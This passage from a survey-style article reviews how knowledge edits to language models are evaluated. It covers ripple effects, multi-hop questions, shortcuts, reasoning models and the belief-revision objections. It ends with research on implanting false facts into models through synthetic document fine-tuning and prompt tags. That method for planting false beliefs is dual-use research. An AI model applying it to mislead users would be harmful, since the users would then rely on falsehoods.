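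The synonym test is hard to object to. The symmetry test gives less clear results when the new fact is false. If an edit makes Rome the capital of another country, "Rome is the capital of" has two defensible endings, because Rome was already the capital of Italy and the edit doesn't specify whether it still is. A model that answers "Italy" may have failed to absorb the edit, or it may have kept a fact that the edit did not require it to drop.

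### Everything near the edited fact

RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, covers more kinds of consequence. Its data tables list 4,000 edits, half recent facts and half false ones, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The examples below use an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for ROME on GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of facts.

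| Test | Example | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Composition through the new object | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's profession | 37.9% |
| Composition from another subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling | 37.7% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has the new sibling | at least 86.8% |
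| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | no average given |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only test questions for which the unedited model could supply the necessary facts, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the low scores. The last row covers questions about facts that the edit should have left alone. The unedited model had answered these questions correctly, but after the edit it got fewer than four in ten right.

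The filter probably also explains why edited models do so well on aliases here and so badly in Yao and colleagues' tests. An alias stays in the test only if the unedited model already gave the right answer for it, which removes most of the names that the model doesn't connect with the subject. The marking is also lenient, since an answer counts as correct if the target appears anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

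Across models and editing methods, the average score over all six tests ranged from 38% to 66%. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, where edits have the most consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts, also identifies logical generalisation as the hardest category.

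The most useful comparison is with a prompt that begins "Imagine that" and then states the new fact. On the random facts, LLaMA with seven billion parameters averaged 82.5% with this prompt and 48.7% after ROME's edits. So the same model could work out most of the consequences when the fact was in its prompt, but far fewer when ROME had edited the fact into its weights.

Cohen and colleagues labelled 200 failures after ROME's edits to LLaMA and found that the model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of them. It avoided answering in 45%, with phrases such as "a mystery", and wrote something wrong or unrelated in 34.5%. So in many of the failures, the edit seems to have disrupted how the model handles the subject, which is consistent with the specificity score.

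### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a dataset of questions that require combining two to four facts, at least one of them edited. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister, the model should name a different person as the Prime Minister's spouse. GPT-J answered 43.4% of the questions correctly by the old facts before editing, but only 7.6% correctly by the new facts after ROME's edits.

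The model answered only 43.4% of the multi-step questions correctly before it was edited, so it could not be expected to get a perfect score afterwards. Errors also accumulate over several steps. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, it completes four steps only 41% of the time. Neither point explains the fall to 7.6%, less than a fifth of the starting score, but both are reasons not to treat a low multi-step score as a measure of how often the edit failed.

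*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J separately on the edited step, the unedited step and the whole two-step question, so that a reader can see which part failed. It also separates 240 cases in which the edited fact comes first from 359 in which it comes second. The order should matter for ROME, because ROME ties the new answer to the subject's name. When the edited fact comes second, the question doesn't contain that name, and the model has to infer the subject from the first step. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) offers a related explanation, that models retrieve such later facts in deeper layers, which ordinary edits leave unchanged.

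A model can also skip the edited fact altogether. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the question of which continent will host the next Olympic Games. There are two ways to reach an answer:

1. Work out the host country, then its continent. If the host is Japan, the answer is Asia. After an edit that makes France the host, the answer becomes Europe.
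2. Go straight from "next Olympic Games" to "Asia", because the two appeared together in the training text. An edit to the host country has no effect on this route.

Both routes give the same answer before the edit, so nobody can tell from the output which one the model uses. The shortcut still gives the old answer afterward, even if the edit to the host country worked.

Models have many opportunities to learn shortcuts. Ju and colleagues took 3,000 MQuAKE questions and, for more than two thirds of them, found at least one Wikipedia paragraph containing both the starting subject and the final answer. "Fanta" and "Atlanta", where Fanta's manufacturer has its headquarters, appeared together 25,834 times. They attribute about 20% of failures to shortcuts. For ROME, they found at least one such failure in 14.6% of cases on GPT-J and 24.1% on LLaMA-2, and these cases tended to involve subjects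 and answers that often appear together.

They tried to confirm the mechanism by using the knowledge-neuron search to compare the neurons behind a multi-step answer with those behind its single steps. This is weak support, because the overlap was about 3% whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning, with differences of only fractions of a percentage point. Better evidence is that erasing the neurons they linked to frequent shortcuts reduced this kind of failure and raised the overall success rate.

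An editor can score too low when the model takes shortcuts and too high when the model makes lucky guesses. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore proposes counting an answer only if every intermediate answer is also correct. This works for systems that write out their steps, but it doesn't show what happened inside a model that gives only the final answer.

*DeepEdit* (2024) found that conflicts between edits made MQuAKE's listed answers wrong for 998 of the 3,000 questions in a widely used subset. Suppose one record makes France the Olympic host and lists "Europe" as the answer, while another moves France to Africa. With both edits in the same model, "Africa" is correct, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. Such conflicts arise only when researchers apply the records together, so they distort tests of mass editing much more than tests of one record at a time. A difference of a few points between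 two methods on the pooled questions is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset in *MQuAKE-Remastered* and argue that research on multi-step editing can only advance with reliable evaluations.

### Models that reason before answering

GPT-2, GPT-J and the first LLaMA, all now old models, answered most of these questions straight away. Newer models often write out their reasoning first. In principle that should help, because it splits a multi-step question into single questions, which editing methods handle best. But it also gives the model more chances to revert to the old fact.

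The second effect seems to dominate for edits to the weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* reports that such edits do worse on reasoning models than on general-purpose ones. The edit can make the model produce the right next token, but the model's reasoning then often returns to the outdated fact. AlphaEdit kept accuracy on reasoning tasks close to the original model's but had trouble with locality and portability, which a benchmark of mathematics problems would not have shown.

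*CRANE* (2026) found three kinds of failure in reasoning models that handle images as well as text. Teacher forcing and exact match detect none of them because neither evaluates the reasoning. *CRANE* replaces them with four measures that use another language model to inspect the whole reasoning chain. One tracks whether the reasoning used the intermediate entity, a concern that also led *PokeMQA* to check every step.

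### Whether the demand is fair

Niu and colleagues take these failures as further evidence that MLP layers don't store knowledge, a view they base partly on their grammar experiments. They argue that ROME only changes associations between tokens, and does so inconsistently across different expressions of the same fact. Their argument is persuasive for the city in which Humphrey studied. If a model answers that he studied at Harvard, that Harvard is in Massachusetts, and that he studied in Dublin, those answers can't all be right.

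Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, object that researchers often can't specify what the right consequences are. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how to change one's beliefs in response to new information, and list twelve open problems. Several bear directly on these tests:

- **Many possible worlds.** If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. No probability for "Obama is American" is clearly the right one.
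- **Remote consequences.** If the moon were made of cheese, did the Apollo missions bring back cheese and call it rock? The most drastic edits would be the best test of an editor, and they are also the ones whose consequences nobody can list.
- **Uncertain links.** Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous. By how much is a question for experts, who may disagree.
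- **Missing context.** An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source and no evidence. A person would want both before deciding what else to revise.

The problem affects even rules that look like logic. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should stay the same when an edit gives him a new sibling. Elsewhere they describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would give Prince a new mother. The rule can also fail for half-siblings, who may have different mothers.

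Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It was trained on text by many authors who contradict each other, and it may reproduce different authors' views in different contexts. When an edit fails to spread to the new fact's consequences, the editing method could be at fault, the model could be generally unable to stay consistent, or it could never have been consistent because it imitates conflicting sources.

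To separate these, they built an artificial world in which the right consequences have exact values. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things, with links between facts, so that where someone studied affects what job they are likely to have. They trained a small model of 83 million parameters on the text and computed what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from it. For a job *j* and the possible schools *u*, the reasoner uses

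P(j) = Σ P(j | u) P(u)

where the sum runs over the schools. Suppose an edit raises the probability that Grace Stone Coates attended San Salvador University to 0.95. If 40% of that university's people in the corpus are politicians, against 2% elsewhere, the probability that she is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.38.

Hase and colleagues edited the model with a small LoRA update. When the edit to one fact should also have changed a second fact, the model gave the new version of the first fact 100% of the time and the correct version of the second 1% of the time. The edit hardly changed the model's output for facts about other people.

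The 1% is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. The test uses only cases where the old answer is wrong, so a model that leaves the second fact unchanged scores about zero. In the artificial world, a person's job is drawn only from what is typical of their school, so changing the school should change the job. But the model was trained on text that stated Coates's old job directly. A person with that much direct evidence would reasonably conclude that she still became a film producer, but after a different degree.

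The experiment better supports another part of the objection, that unedited models are incoherent too. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the model's error on that rule was 0.22 before any edit and 0.23 afterwards. The inconsistency therefore can't be blamed on the editing method. However, this model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

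The two sides disagree less than it appears. It is fair to test consequences that follow from the new fact together with something the model demonstrably knows, such as the location of Harvard. The "Imagine that" prompt shows whether the model can work out those consequences at all. For a question about Humphrey's career, however, the expected answer is only the researcher's guess about what would have happened if the new fact were true.

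### Writing the consequences down

Slocum and colleagues avoid much of the uncertainty by describing the false world before they implant it. For each fact, they write several paragraphs of background, supporting reasoning and implications. If the false fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, they can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length or something keeps it the same. Another model then turns the description into the thousands of documents used for synthetic document fine-tuning.

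They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with a persuasive prompt, on three tests of how far a fact spreads. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450 °F, the tests look like this:

- **Tasks.** Write the code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe.
- **Direct consequences.** Describe the safety rules for hot surfaces in a commercial bakery, without any mention of cakes at 450 °F in the question.
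- **Estimates.** Work out a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.

A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues excluded ambiguous answers. Models trained on documents used the false fact in all three tests, though less so when the claim was blatantly false. The false inverse cube law affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest.

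The prompted models also did well on these three tests, but they often retracted the fact when challenged. So drawing the right consequences isn't enough to show that a model treats a fact as true, just as a person can reason correctly from a premise they are only imagining.

It is also unclear how much the document-trained models worked out for themselves. The descriptions include implications, and the documents repeat them in many forms, so an answer about bakery safety may be recalled from a document on bakery safety. An answer counts as inference only if the consequence appears in none of the documents. Consequences for bakery budgets and distant planets probably meet this condition, but they may not.

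Longer reasoning did not restore the true fact in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in it, one at a time, and made it reason for longer in four different ways, up to about 1,200 tokens. The length of the reasoning had almost no relation to how often its answers fitted the false fact. In one case the reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F, but the final answer was still the false figure, 450 °F. Direct edits to the weights of reasoning models had the opposite result, though different researchers ran the two experiments on different facts.

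The newest results come from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). Mainly using Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, they tried to train one model to treat any fact inside a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested it on new facts. They counted an answer as a success only if it followed the fact and neither the answer nor the reasoning cited the prompt as the source.

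On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 to 86%. On direct consequences and estimates, the new model did almost as well as models trained on documents about the single fact in question, except for events after the model's original training data ended. It did worse on practical tasks, where it mentioned the prompt more often, and it backed down more easily when a user pushed back. Further training that rewarded it for not citing the prompt raised the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure makes it harder to trust.

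Document training can make a model worse at telling real names from fictional ones, which none of the consequence tests would reveal. Sutradhar and Roger gave their models the text "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", with a real or fictional name in place of *e*, and measured the probability of "real". They subtracted the average for 24 fictional names from the average for 24 real ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of the separation, while the model trained on thousands of tagged facts kept most of it. All of these models scored about the same as the original on three standard tests of general ability.
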